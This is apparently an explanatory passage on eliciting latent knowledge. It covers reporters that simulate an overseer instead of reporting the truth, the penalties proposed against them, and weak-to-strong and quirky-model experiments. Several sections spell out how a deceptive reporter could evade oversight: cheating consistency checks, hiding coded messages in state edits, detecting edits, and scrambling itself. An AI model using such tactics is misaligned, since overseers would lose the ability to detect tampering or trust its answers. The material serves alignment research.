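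Christiano and colleagues nevertheless base their counterexample on a reporter that models people without the predictor's help. Denying the reporter access to the predictor's knowledge of people wouldn't stop it from learning to simulate them, and simulation could still be simpler than translation. The counterexample also works for predictors in any domain, including those that never need to predict a person. They also doubt that the predictor's model of people could make the problem easier. The simulating and translating reporters both fully specify how the human answers questions, so simplifying that part helps both equally, and which reporter is simpler depends on the rest of the predictor.

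A simulator of an assisted human can at first reuse less of the predictor's computation than a simulator of an unassisted human, because ordinary training footage shows few people who have taken a course with AI assistants. But the predictor will often already represent the facts that the assistants taught, since it uses them in its own forecasts. The simulator then only needs to determine which of these facts the operator has learned. If the same network serves as both predictor and assistant, it may already represent this too.

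### The Game of Life as a worked example

*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* came out of a week's work with Christiano on mismatched world models, and ARC's fuller report superseded it. In the Game of Life, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three, and every other cell is dead in the next step. The predictor takes all the histories of the grid that obey these rules, discards those that don't fit the observations, and forecasts from the rest.

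Humans explain the cell counts they see with a short list of objects:

| Object | Live cells | Behaviour | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Varies | Grows and shrinks at random | Forms when two objects collide |
| Stable | Varies | Stays still | Active turns into it on 10% of steps |
| A | 4 | Stays still | Active decays to it on 5% of steps |
| B | 3 | Moves back and forth | Active decays to it on 3% of steps |
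| C | 6 to 8 | Flickers between these sizes | Active decays to it on 1% of steps |
| D | 5 | Moves diagonally at speed 1 | Active emits it on 2% of steps |
| E | 13 | Moves horizontally or vertically at speed 2 | Active emits it on 0.1% of steps |

"Active" and "stable" are catch-all terms for whatever humans can't identify. Each of the other objects corresponds to a precise pattern of cells, but humans don't know these patterns.

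As before, the translator looks for an object's cell pattern in the predictor's histories, while the simulator works only from the cell counts.

Christiano and colleagues compare description lengths by assuming that it takes little code to extract the counts, to check whether a place contains a given cell pattern, or to check whether a human's account of events contains a given object. That leaves the translator's list of cell patterns and the simulator's copy of the human's rules about how objects behave. As objects get larger, the translator's length grows in proportion to the number of cells, because it has to store every cell of each pattern. The human's rules grow more slowly, because an object that moves diagonally still moves diagonally when it is larger. For example, storing an irregular pattern of 1,000 by 1,000 cells takes about a million bits, and storing one of 10,000 by 10,000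 takes about 100 million. The human's entry for the larger object needs little more than a larger number in the column for live cells.

For large enough objects, the simulator can be faster than the translator as well as shorter. Christiano and colleagues assume that extracting the counts, finding the cell pattern for an object, and checking a human's account for an object all take little time. The translator then spends most of its time comparing a pattern with the grid cell by cell, which takes time proportional to the pattern's size. The simulator spends most of its time checking which accounts fit the counts. They also assume that when objects get larger, humans observe the world in larger blocks, so the time needed for this check grows more slowly than the number of cells.

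The example shows that a translator can need a lot of computation even when it reuses the predictor's inferences. The predictor has already computed the state of every cell, so the translator does no new inference about them, but the computation it needs still grows with the size of the pattern.

The strength of the result depends on the assumptions. Counting the live cells in a block requires checking every cell, so extracting the counts takes little compute only if the simulator can take them from the predictor, which already computes them to compare its histories with the observations. A pattern made of repeated parts would have a shorter description than a list of its cells. A translator could also save time by checking a random sample of cells, if few other patterns look similar.

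The simulator may also need a lot of computation, even if the amount grows slowly. In the version Christiano and colleagues write out, the human considers every possible account of events. With 30 uncertain yes-or-no events, there are over a billion accounts to check. If each check takes one step, comparing a million cells would be about 1,000 times faster than simulation, and simulation would become faster only for patterns of more than about a billion cells. Their claim that simulation can take less computation could still be true, since objects can be as large as the example needs, but the example doesn't show how large a realistic predictor would have to be.

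AI help could change the comparison. If the assistants taught people the rules for cells and the pattern behind each object, the assisted human's model would be almost the same as the predictor's. A simulator that used all of this knowledge would have to work backwards from counts to cells, and five live cells can be arranged in a 1,000 by 1,000 block in about 8 × 10²⁷ ways. It would also have to copy the list of patterns, so its description would no longer be shorter than the translator's. But a simulator that does best-effort inference could keep using the old rules about objects wherever they give the right label, and work with cells only where the training questions require it.

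The example also favours teaching more than most would. Christiano and colleagues say that if a predictor and its overseers differed only in such a clean way about physics, ordinary science would be an unusually good candidate to outperform gradient descent. In that case, they say, suitable penalties would also probably make the right translation relatively easy to find.

Even when simulation is simpler than translation, training that starts from an honest reporter might not reach it. Some entrants to the prize contest proposed growing the predictor gradually and updating the reporter at each step. Translation may be the simplest option for a simple predictor, and switching to simulation later always adds at least a fixed amount of complexity. For example, if the switch adds 1,000 units of complexity and each update to the translator adds 10, each update adds less than the switch would, even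 after hundreds of updates have made the translator more complex than the simulator.

The Alignment Research Center objects that a small change in the predictor may require a large change in the translator. Suppose the predictor has been forecasting the Game of Life cell by cell and begins to forecast some regions in terms of gliders, the five-cell objects that humans call D. The new method may contribute only a little to the forecast at first, but the translator needs a new set of rules to read it. If these rules take 5,000 units, adding a simulator for the new method takes fewer. The reporter will then probably translate what the predictor represents as cells and simulate a human for what it represents as gliders.

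## Ways to make the simulation more expensive

When two reporters fit the training labels equally well, a trainer can still penalize one more than the other. Christiano and colleagues describe several ways to do this that could accompany assisted labelling. The Alignment Research Center collected more through its 2022 prize contest, which drew 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. Each measure rules out some simulators, and the center published counterexamples to all the main families of proposals, describing the simulators that remain.

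### Questions that are easy if you know what happened

The most direct measure is to penalise computing time and choose training episodes where the penalty makes a difference. The operator stages episodes with questions that are easy for someone who knows what happened but take a lot of work to answer from the evidence.

Suppose the operator uses a long series of actuator movements to carry the diamond behind a panel and into one of 10,000 drawers. The operator chose the drawer, so they can label the episode immediately. The predictor has already tracked the movements because they affect later footage, so the translator only needs to look up where the diamond ended up. The simulator must reconstruct the route from the actions and the video. Say this reconstruction takes 50,000 units of computation and the lookup takes 2,000. If each unit adds one millionth to the total loss, the penalty is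 0.05 for the simulator and 0.002 for the translator.

This works only if the predictor has solved the puzzle, so an encrypted message gives the translator no advantage. There must also be no shortcut that takes less computation. If one drawer stays slightly open, the simulator can look for that in the footage. It could also learn to read the diamond's route from the predictor and still simulate a human for everything else. Christiano and colleagues have no general method for creating suitable episodes and would rely on highly skilled people to devise them case by case.

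AI assistants can help the operator design harder puzzles, and Christiano and colleagues think that combining deliberately tricky episodes with methods like debate may catch many bad reporters. But if the assistants also teach the operator a quick way to trace routes, the simulator can also save time by copying it.

Some entrants to the contest proposed hiding random parts of the input, so that the simulator would have to predict whether the human had seen a decisive clue. The Alignment Research Center answers that a simulator can give the best answer under this uncertainty, using the fact that the human was confident enough to label the episode. Gaps in the footage make inference harder for the simulator, but also for any predictor with the same gaps.

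### Penalising reliance on late computation

The predictor works out its forecast of the video last, so by then it must have worked out what happens to the diamond. A reporter that needs the forecast to answer a question about the diamond is therefore suspect. To discourage this, the trainer can penalize the reporter for all the computation behind every activation it reads, as well as for its own computation. Without the penalty on its own computation, the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and redo the rest itself.

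Suppose the predictor works through an episode in chronological order, in 100 steps. A thief puts up a fake screen and takes the diamond at step 70, and the screen rips on camera at step 95. The translator can answer "no" at step 70, but the simulator has to wait for the rest of the video, since the rip determines what a human will believe. The penalty therefore favours the translator by about 30 steps.

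The counterexample is a robber who tampers with the camera before deciding whether to steal anything. At step 40 the robber makes sure the camera will always show the diamond, leaving no clue that a human could find. The robber takes the diamond at step 70, but only if nobody can detect the theft. The human's belief is therefore settled 30 steps before the diamond's fate is. A reporter can exploit this by answering "yes" as soon as it finds an argument that either the diamond will be safe or the human will believe it is safe.

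This shortcut needs to save time only occasionally in training. For example, the camera might freeze on a picture of the diamond at step 40 of an episode in which nobody enters the vault. The translator may have to follow events to the end to be sure the diamond stays where it is. The other reporter answers "yes" at step 40, and the operator, who locked the vault, gives the same label. With a very large predictor, each further step takes so much computation that a long search for such arguments saves computation overall, even if it rarely succeeds.

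Assisted labels restrict the shortcut without removing it. If the operator stages thefts behind a frozen camera and labels them correctly, a reporter that trusts every frozen image will score worse. But it can switch to a narrower rule and answer "yes" once it is clear that the assisted operator won't confidently conclude that the diamond is gone. That rule still fails for tampering in the understanding gap.

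Several contest entries tried to limit which activations the reporter can read instead of charging for late ones. The Alignment Research Center found a problem with each way of choosing them:

- If the reporter chooses, a small set of activations sometimes reveals what the human will believe before any equally small set reveals the truth.
- If the trainer fixes the set in advance, an honest reporter may be unable to answer. A predictor might store its conclusions as a list of sentences, with the position of each depending on the order in which it noticed things.
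- If the set is random, nearly every set that is large enough for translation may also be large enough for simulation.

Another entry would compress the predictor's state until it could still be used to answer the training questions but no longer revealed the footage. The most compact code might come from human simulation, since it would keep only distinctions that matter to a human. Finding that code seems to take a lot of computation. The simplest method lists every possible world, and 40 independent yes-or-no facts already give about a trillion worlds. The Center accepts that compression makes a bad reporter's job harder, but thinks approximations that need little computation could exist in some settings.

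### Checking answers against each other

A simulator handles each episode separately, so a trainer can look for patterns across episodes that an honest reporter would be unlikely to produce. A simple check compares the reporter's answers on two episodes with nearly the same actions and footage, one with obvious tampering and one with hidden tampering. If the reporter mentions tampering only in the obvious case, it may well be simulating a human.

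Christiano and colleagues illustrate a subtler check with invented numbers. A robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops them. The vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened. If the two events are independent, the diamond looks safe in about 2% of episodes.

Some episodes include an innocent-looking action, such as reading one memory location again and again. The predictor has learned that this can corrupt nearby memory, so it gives tampering a 49% chance in these episodes. Humans can notice the action but don't know what it does, so they still give tampering a 1% chance. The predictor therefore predicts that the diamond will look safe in about 50% of these episodes, while humans expect about 2%.

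The simulator takes the 50% chance that the diamond looks intact from the predictor's forecasts, then explains each forecast as a human would. When a human sees an intact diamond, tampering and a successful defence seem equally likely, so the simulator gives each a chance of about 25%. If the two were independent, both would happen in about 6% of episodes. But a human who has one explanation for the intact image doesn't need the other, so the simulator gives both together a chance of only about 0.25%. (Christiano and colleagues give 0.5%, which is the chance among episodes where the diamond looks safe.) The translator gives 49% for tampering, 1% for a successful defence and about 0.5% for both, as expected if they are independent.

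The simulator's answers thus contain a strong negative correlation that comes from human inference and not from the vault. Let a be the predictor's chance that the diamond looks safe given the action, and b the human's chance. If both treat the two events as independent and agree on the chance of a successful defence, then:

Simulator's chance of both ÷ chance of both if independent = b / a

Simulator's chance that the diamond is safe ÷ predictor's chance = a / b

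Here a is about 50% and b is about 2%, so the simulator underestimates the chance of the combination by a factor of about 25 and overestimates the chance of a safe diamond by about the same factor. AI help can change b by teaching people what the action does. The table shows the simulator's answers as the human's estimate of the chance of tampering rises towards the predictor's 49%.

| Human's chance of tampering, given the action | Simulator: tampering | Simulator: diamond safe | Simulator: both | Both, if independent |
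|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24.9% | 24.9% | 0.25% | 6.2% |
| 10% | 45.4% | 4.5% | 0.45% | 2.1% |
| 25% | 48.1% | 1.9% | 0.48% | 0.92% |
| 49% | 49% | 1% | 0.49% | 0.49% |

The anomaly and the error shrink by the same factor. When the human's figure reaches 49%, the simulator gives the same answers as the translator, so the check can no longer distinguish them, but by then there is no error for this action.

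The check is therefore most useful for actions that people can notice but don't yet understand. Even where AI assistants can't explain anything, they could suggest properties to sort the episodes by. If a property is too alien for people to pick out even with this help, they can't run the check on it.

When applying the check, the trainer has to determine the direction of the false correlation before penalising it, because the correlation is positive where humans expect the diamond to look safe more often than the predictor does. Real events may also be related. For example, if the vault has the resources to stop the robber or to corrupt the camera, but not both, an honest reporter would also show a negative correlation, although a weaker one than the simulator's.

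### How a simulator could pass the checks

A simulator that accounts for the checks can adjust its answers. It starts with the human's conclusions, searches for combinations of events where those conclusions would produce a telltale correlation, and shifts its answers to counteract the correlation while keeping them compatible with the footage. This could even make it look more consistent than the translator, because human expectations contain systematic errors that an honest reporter doesn't reproduce.

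Most of this work depends on the human's model, so the compute it needs doesn't grow with the predictor. The exception is finding out whether humans over- or underestimate how often the diamond looks safe after a given action. The obvious way is to run the predictor on many episodes with that action, which takes a lot of compute if the predictor is very large.

A way that takes less computation is to use a model only slightly better than the human's. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, the human's model has size N, the intermediate model 2N and the predictor 10¹² N. If running a model takes computation in proportion to its size, a million runs of the intermediate model take 500,000 times less computation than one pass through the whole predictor. The intermediate model only has to show which way the human is wrong in the cases that the trainer checks, so it doesn't have to know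 everything the predictor knows.

Better AI help makes the human's model larger, and a useful intermediate model must then contain information that the assisted human lacks. This increases the computation the simulator needs, but if N grows a thousandfold while the predictor stays the same, a million runs still take only 1/500 as much computation as one pass through the predictor.

Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, because people usually need a preference for simple explanations, as well as consistency, to choose between stories. The researchers are less sure that cheating always takes little computation. If the trainer picks groups of episodes at random, a reporter has to answer about one episode without information about which others its answer must fit. They compare this to questioning two witnesses in separate rooms. In complexity theory, a questioner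 with limited computing power can verify many more claims with two witnesses who can't communicate than with one, because agreeing on a false story for every possible question can be extremely hard. They therefore leave open the possibility that some consistency check could make translation much faster to compute than cheating.

One prize-winning proposal checks whether a reporter's answers change smoothly between similar episodes. Suppose a thief puts up a fake screen in one second, then halves the time on each attempt until, on the tenth, the screen goes up between two camera frames. The simulator answers that the diamond is gone on the first nine attempts and safe on the tenth, while the translator's answers hardly change. The trainer could therefore penalise sudden jumps between episodes in which the predictor's activations are close. But the Alignment Research Center points out that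 close activations can represent very different situations. If the predictor stores sentences, inserting the word "not" is a small change that can reverse the meaning, so the translator's answer would have to change suddenly too.

In 2021 Christiano and colleagues were most excited about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. Humans expect that a diamond in the room at minute 10 will probably still be there at minute 11. A translator might meet this expectation because one neuron in the predictor represents the diamond at minute 10, another represents it at minute 11, and a strong connection links them. A simulator meets it largely by searching for stories that humans find consistent. If a trainer could trace why the answers are consistent, that reason would be hard for a simulator to fake, but Christiano and colleagues had no definition of a reason precise enough to use in training.

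### Hiding what the overseers know

Simulating the assisted human requires the knowledge that human has. The trainer can make this harder by withholding some labels from the predictor, so that the predictor lacks a complete record of which attacks the overseers can recognise.

Suppose a reporter finds an attack in the predictor's state and estimates a 90% chance that the assistants have taught the operator about it. Its best guess at the label is then "the diamond is gone", which is true whether or not the operator knows. If the chance were 10%, its best guess would be "safe". Uncertainty about what the overseers know can therefore lead the reporter to answer honestly about facts that they probably understand, but it does little to prevent false answers about facts that they almost certainly don't.

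*Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (Christiano, 2021) considers a broader version, which withholds information about what humans are like, or about details of the training process, so that an AI system can't easily predict people and answers honestly instead. This addresses simulators that reuse existing knowledge of human behaviour. Christiano doubted that it would stop a simulator that translates observations into the human's picture of the world, because training a model to answer questions already gives it enough information to infer that picture. He also disliked relying on a fixed set of secrets while the AI system becomes steadily more sophisticated.

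Secrecy is even harder to combine with AI help. Assistants that teach people need a lot of information about what people understand. If they share a network with the predictor, that information is available to the predictor too. Separate networks would preserve secrecy better, but the developer would then have to train each one on the knowledge that both need.

The opposite approach is to tell the model how capable each overseer was. Some contest entries would train on labels from a series of increasingly careful overseers and hope that the model extrapolates to the truth. The Alignment Research Center objects that the model may extrapolate only to a somewhat better overseer, who can still miss some kinds of tampering. Tagging each label with the overseer's position in the series doesn't solve this, because the model may learn how the labels arise for each tag and behave badly when given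 a tag that no real overseer could have produced. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* has to avoid the same failure when developers ask for the standard of an ideal evaluator.

### Editing the predictor's state

An overseer can know a fact without observing it by putting it into the predictor's state themselves. In another winning proposal, a human chooses a question and an answer different from the reporter's, for instance that the diamond is gone. The trainer makes the smallest change to the predictor's state that leads the reporter to give this answer, recomputes everything that depends on the change, and asks the reporter further questions. The human then judges whether the answers are consistent with each other.

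This should expose a simulator when an edit removes the diamond but leaves the forecast image unchanged. The overseer knows the diamond is gone because they asked for the change, but a reporter that looks only at the forecast would still describe the diamond as safe. The overseer doesn't need to understand how such a theft could happen, so in principle this measure can help in the understanding gap, where correct labels can't.

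Making the edit is the hard part. If the reporter reads a small, fixed group of variables for each answer, the trainer can change those variables. But if the information is spread across the predictor, or stored in a different place each time, it is unclear what to change. Using the reporter to find the right change also means relying on the reporter that the edit is supposed to test.

The Alignment Research Center describes how a simulator could exploit this. The reporter watches one part of the predictor's state for signs of editing. If that part looks normal, the reporter simulates a human. If it doesn't, the reporter reads the change as a coded message, such as "answer as if the diamond were gone", and simulates a human who has been told this. A message that specifies one of 1,000 questions and a yes-or-no answer takes only 11 bits, whereas removing a diamond from a detailed model of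 a room may require thousands of changes. Since the trainer looks for the smallest edit that works, the search will find the message.

The trainer could add noise to the edited state to destroy messages, but a reporter can repeat a message in many places, and the noise may also disturb the translator's answers. Using one reporter to choose the edit and another to answer the questions would help, unless training leads both to the same code or one can decode the other's messages.

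### Rewarding reporters for what only translation provides

A translator's answers depend on details of the predictor that a simulator ignores. Contest entrants tried to reward this dependence, for example by favouring reporters whose answers change when the predictor's state changes. A simulator can satisfy that reward by using the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the many stories a human would find compatible with the footage.

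A stronger version requires the answers to be useful to another AI, which might have to guess the predictor's activations from them. The reporter can then encode information in its choice of words. Restricting it to short answers and checking their consistency makes this harder, but it could still encode information in answers about facts that humans can't check and that affect nothing else. The Alignment Research Center's extreme example is a reporter that invents events on the dark side of the moon for this purpose. The trainer can drop irrelevant questions like these. But when a human can't rule out tampering, the reporter could also encode information in its answer about whether tampering took place.

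Christiano and colleagues suggested penalising reporters that work with many different predictors. A translator is like a dictionary for one predictor and would give nonsense with another, whereas a simulator works with any predictor that represents the videos in the same way. But a simulator can avoid the penalty by quickly checking that it has the expected predictor and outputting nonsense if it doesn't. Memorising enough to make this check adds little to the length of the simulator's description if the predictor follows a few simple rules.

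Two contest entries would also penalise a reporter if a small modification made it work with other predictors. Other entries would penalise a reporter if its activations helped another model predict human behaviour. The Alignment Research Center responds to both ideas that a simulator could be scrambled so thoroughly that adapting it would be as hard as building a new one. Scrambling increases the resources the simulator needs, but if simulation needed far fewer resources than translation to begin with, the scrambled simulator may still need fewer.

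### Several reporters and one alarm

No single measure works against every simulator, so in practice Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different penalties, architectures and sources of labels, and reject a plan if any of them reports tampering. A team using AI assistants could also vary the amount of help, training one reporter on labels from unaided humans, one on labels from a taught operator and one on labels from full debates.

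If a reporter does well in training and fails later, it is most probably because it does something like simulating a human. When one reporter gives an alarming answer that no human would have given, that answer therefore deserves attention even if all the other reporters disagree, so a majority vote would be the wrong rule. This reasoning no longer holds if the trainer rewards reporters for alarming answers or for being different from each other. Some contest entries proposed selecting reporters that agree with the rest, but if training tends to produce human simulators, this selects for more of them.

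Combining reporters that simulate humans with different amounts of help adds less protection than it would if the reporters' misses were independent. Of the 1,000 hidden thefts in the earlier example, unaided humans detected 600, assisted humans 900 and humans with further help 980. Each group detects everything that the less informed groups detect, so three reporters that simulate these groups together miss the same 20 thefts as the best one. If their misses were independent, all three would miss only about one theft in 1,000. Adding a translator would reduce the number of missed thefts to zero, and the Alignment Research Center thinks that getting even one translator into the group would achieve most of what it wants.

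Rejecting a plan whenever any reporter rejects it causes more false alarms. If each reporter wrongly rejects 1% of safe plans, and the errors are independent, ten reporters reject about 10% and a hundred reject about 63%. This matters most when few safe plans exist. However, a measure that accidentally favours a simulator does no harm to the other reporters, so a team can try penalties it isn't sure about. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that a combination of these measures would work in practice when the predictor simply has a different picture of the world, but they think it is almost certain to fail for large models that learn or plan internally.

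### A translator somewhere inside the reporter

Christiano and colleagues also have a weaker goal than making honesty the best policy in training. They would be content if the reporter with the lowest total loss contained a translator, even if it sometimes used other methods that gave wrong answers. They think the hardest part of the problem may be finding any task for which translation is the best tool.

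The reporter in the robber example comes close to meeting this goal. To stop early, it looks for an argument either that the diamond is safe or that the human will believe it is safe. Finding arguments about the diamond itself requires some knowledge of how to translate. If a trainer knew that the reporter combined a translator with this one shortcut, they could search for a translator that scores well when paired with the shortcut, and then use the translator alone.

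Usually the trainer won't know the shortcuts in advance. Christiano and colleagues suggest finding them with imitative generalisation, which searches for knowledge people can use. An assisted human would do the same task as the reporter, with the same labels and penalties, and the search would look for whatever information helps them score best. This might include a translation guide and tricks for answering quickly. Afterwards, the trainer would ask the same human to ignore the tricks and use the guide to answer truthfully.

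Presenting this information in a form that people can use may take more computation than training a reporter to use it directly, so competitiveness is again a concern. The penalties must also be strong enough to make translation worthwhile. If simulating the assisted human without translation still incurs only a small penalty, the best reporter will contain no translator to extract. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible, though less than 50% likely, that better versions of the time, late-computation and consistency penalties would usually be strong enough.

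## How to test whether a trained reporter follows the truth or its overseer

Penalties and varied labels may make a direct translator more likely, but a developer still has to check which reporter training produced. The training loss can't show this, so the developer needs questions that the overseer gets wrong but someone else can answer correctly.

Nobody can supply correct answers about facts in the understanding gap, so researchers test reporters on a subject the researchers know well. An overseer who knows less does the labelling, and the researchers check whether the reporter learns the overseer's mistakes. Christiano proposed such an experiment in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*. Experimenters train a model to answer honestly where its overseers can check the answers, then test whether it stays honest where the overseers can't. For example, people who speak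 no French could supervise answers about French text, and French speakers could grade the answers afterwards.

A commenter on the post put the chance of a negative result above 80%. The commenter thought such a result would count against relying on honesty to generalise, but not against giving overseers AI help, and Christiano agreed. The experiment keeps the overseer's knowledge fixed, so it doesn't test the effect of AI help, which changes the labels.

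### Scoring only the disagreements

A team can run the test in five steps:

1. Choose questions whose answers the experimenters know, about facts that the predictor uses.
2. Choose an overseer who knows less, and record the overseer's answer to every question.
3. Train the reporter on the overseer's labels for some of the questions.
4. Train a second reporter of the same design on the true answers, to see how well such a reporter can do.
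5. Ask both reporters the remaining questions, and score the ones the overseer got wrong separately.

Step 3 is worth running twice, once with all the overseer's labels and once with only the correct ones. If the reporter copies the overseer's errors only in the first run, the wrong labels probably caused the copying. If it copies them in both runs, the training itself favours simulation, as in ARC's counterexample.

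Suppose the test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and the overseer answers 950 correctly. The table compares a pure simulator with a translator that misreads the predictor 6% of the time.

| Reporter | All 1,000 questions | Overseer right (950) | Overseer wrong (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator of the overseer | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| Imperfect translator | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% |

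The simulator has the best overall score, although it gets every disagreement wrong. If a is the overseer's accuracy, r the reporter's accuracy where the overseer is right and d its accuracy where the overseer is wrong, then:

Overall accuracy = a·r + (1 − a)·d

If the overseer is right 95% of the time (a = 95%), changing d from 0 to 100% moves the overall score by only five points. AI help makes this worse by raising a. At a = 99%, the same change moves the score by one point.

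The coin toss shows why d is not enough by itself. On a yes-or-no question, any reporter that disagrees with a wrong answer is automatically right, so the team also has to check r. Questions with many possible answers partly avoid this problem, because a guess is rarely correct.

The test also needs many disagreements. With only 50, a reporter that guesses at random will usually get 18 to 32 right. Measuring d to within about three percentage points takes roughly 1,000 disagreements, which means about 21,000 questions if the overseer is right 95% of the time and five times as many if it is right 99% of the time. A team can save effort by staging episodes that fool the overseer, but the result may not apply to other kinds of deception.

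### What strong models copied from weak ones

The best-known experiment of this kind used a small language model as the overseer. In 2023, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned weak models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on true answers and had them label new examples. Much stronger models from the same family then trained on these labels. The family spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining computation. For comparison, copies of the strong models trained on the true answers. The main measure was:

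Performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

Each term is an accuracy, and the ceiling is the accuracy of the strong model trained on true answers. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1.

On 22 yes-or-no language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, recovery was near zero with the weakest supervisors and could exceed 40% when the two models were closer in size. On predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, recovery was only about 10%. Burns and colleagues also added a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. This didn't help in every setting, but with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly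 80%.

The gap recovered is still an average over all questions, so Burns and colleagues also measured how often student and supervisor gave the same answer. For yes-or-no questions, the formula above gives:

Agreement = a·r + (1 − a)·(1 − d)

Accuracy − agreement = (1 − a)·(2d − 1)

After plain training, the student's agreement with its supervisor was consistently high and often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy, which is possible only if the student copied some of the supervisor's errors. With the confidence term, agreement sometimes fell below the student's own accuracy. In those cases, the second formula implies that the student was right on more than half of the questions its supervisor got wrong.

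The copying developed during training. On the chatbot task, when the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping when accuracy against the true answers peaked would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap on this task and 15 more on the language tasks, but a developer without true answers can't find that peak directly.

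Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, which suggests that larger models may be more likely to learn the translator. But Burns and colleagues warn that this result may not carry over to human overseers. Their students had no particular practice at predicting small language models, whereas future systems will probably be very good at predicting people. Pretraining had also included human answers to similar questions, which may have made the truth unusually easy to elicit.

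A test on images avoided the second problem, because the strong student models had learned from pictures without any labels. Their supervisor, an old image classifier, AlexNet, was right 56.6% of the time. The better student reached 64.2%, which closed about 42% of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling of 74.9%. So a student can be more accurate than its supervisor without having seen such labels before, although this test doesn't show whether that holds for students that are good at predicting their supervisor.

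### Which errors a reporter inherits

Burns and colleagues separately tested what happens when a supervisor is easy to imitate, using simple classifiers applied to a language model's representation of science questions. In one version, the supervisor used only some of the student's features, so the student could reproduce its answers exactly. The student then did little better than the supervisor and agreed with it far more often than the supervisor was right. In another, the experimenters flipped true labels at random to match the supervisor's error rate, and the student became much more accurate than its labels.

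A third version combined the two by randomly flipping some of the labels from a supervisor that the student could imitate. The student's accuracy ended up close to that of the supervisor's original labels. This is the closest case to an assisted operator who makes occasional slips. Training removed the random errors, but the student still learned the supervisor's systematic mistakes.

Correct labels don't guarantee a good result either. In a chess experiment, models were trained only on easy puzzles, with the right moves as labels. They improved on the test puzzles on average, but on hard ones they did about as well as models with no fine-tuning, or slightly worse. The same could happen to a team that labels only the cases its operator is sure of, and the average would again hide it.

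Later theory has looked at why students depart from their supervisors. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes one line of work in which the gain appears when the strong model can't fit the weak model's mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists other assumptions behind existing explanations, such as a student with greater capacity, stronger regularisation or early stopping. It then starts with a student that has none of these advantages and points to the number of examples the teacher labels as a further factor. A simulator of the assisted human is worrying because a capable predictor may be able to fit the overseer's mistakes very well, a possibility these explanations leave out.

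Several of these analyses share a bound, which *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives as:

Student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε)

Misfit measures how far the student's predictions are from the supervisor's labels, and ε is a leftover term. If the supervisor's error is 0.20, the misfit 0.05 and ε 0.01, the student's error is at most 0.20 − 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.16. A student that only simulates its supervisor has no misfit, so the bound doesn't guarantee any improvement. But a developer can't conclude from a large misfit that the student is safe, because ε may be large too. According to the paper, such analyses often assume that the student can represent the true answer, which is uncertain when the predictor and the humans use different concepts.

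*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supports the earlier finding about overtraining. It attributes the main limits to the weak model and the training objective, and recommends using a well-calibrated supervisor and not overtraining the student.

A more accurate overseer doesn't always train a better reporter. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) analyses students that learn from several weak supervisors and inherit only part of each one's errors. Which supervisor is best then depends on the errors the student inherits, and weighting supervisors by their raw errors can be arbitrarily worse than the best weighting. Suppose two forms of AI help each leave 5% of labels wrong, one through scattered mistakes and the other because the operator always misses the same memory attack. The second set of labels may well produce a worse reporter, though both sets are equally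 accurate. A team choosing between forms of help should therefore compare the labels and also test the resulting reporters on cases where the overseer and the truth disagree.

### Two personas in one model

A student that errs in these experiments may lack the knowledge to answer correctly. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, addressed this by building models that could give both the right answer and a particular wrong one. They fine-tuned eight models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets, which made 96 quirky models. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained the name Bob. In the addition dataset, for instance, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 57 + 21 = 78 and accepts 57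 + 21 = 88.

The reporters were probes, simple linear classifiers that read the activations of one layer. In the main test, Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on the easiest quarter of the questions in Alice's prompts and tested it on the hardest quarter in Bob's. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, where guessing gives 0.5. The best kind of probe scored 0.79. This recovered about 75% of the gap between the floor of 0.53, set by probes trained on Bob's labels, and the ceiling of 0.87, set by probes trained on Alice's labels for hard questions. On the questions where Alice and Bob disagree, the output of probes trained on Alice's prompts still matched her answers in Bob's prompts.

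The results depended on details that a developer would have to get right:

- Probes on middle layers transferred well, but probes on later layers sometimes followed whatever the model was about to answer.
- One method looks for a direction in the activations that treats a statement and its negation consistently. It recovered 54% of the gap when it used only Alice's easy questions, and 15% when it used all the questions.
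- With one of the models, Mistral 7B, varying the wording of the prompts cut the average recovery from 63% to 41%.

Mallen and colleagues also built anomaly detectors, which recorded the probe outputs on Alice's easy questions and flagged activations that differed unusually from them. The best detectors separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95, without any examples of Bob's behaviour. This could help a team that has trustworthy cases but no confirmed example of hidden tampering.

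In the experiment, Bob resembles the unaided human and Alice the assisted one. Because Alice is always right, a probe that tracks the truth gives the same answers as one that tracks her opinion, so the experiment can't detect ARC's counterexample for an assisted overseer. Detecting it would take a third persona who is right in some cases where Alice is wrong. The fine-tuning also taught the models the correct answers directly, which may have made those answers easier to find than knowledge a predictor picks up by itself.

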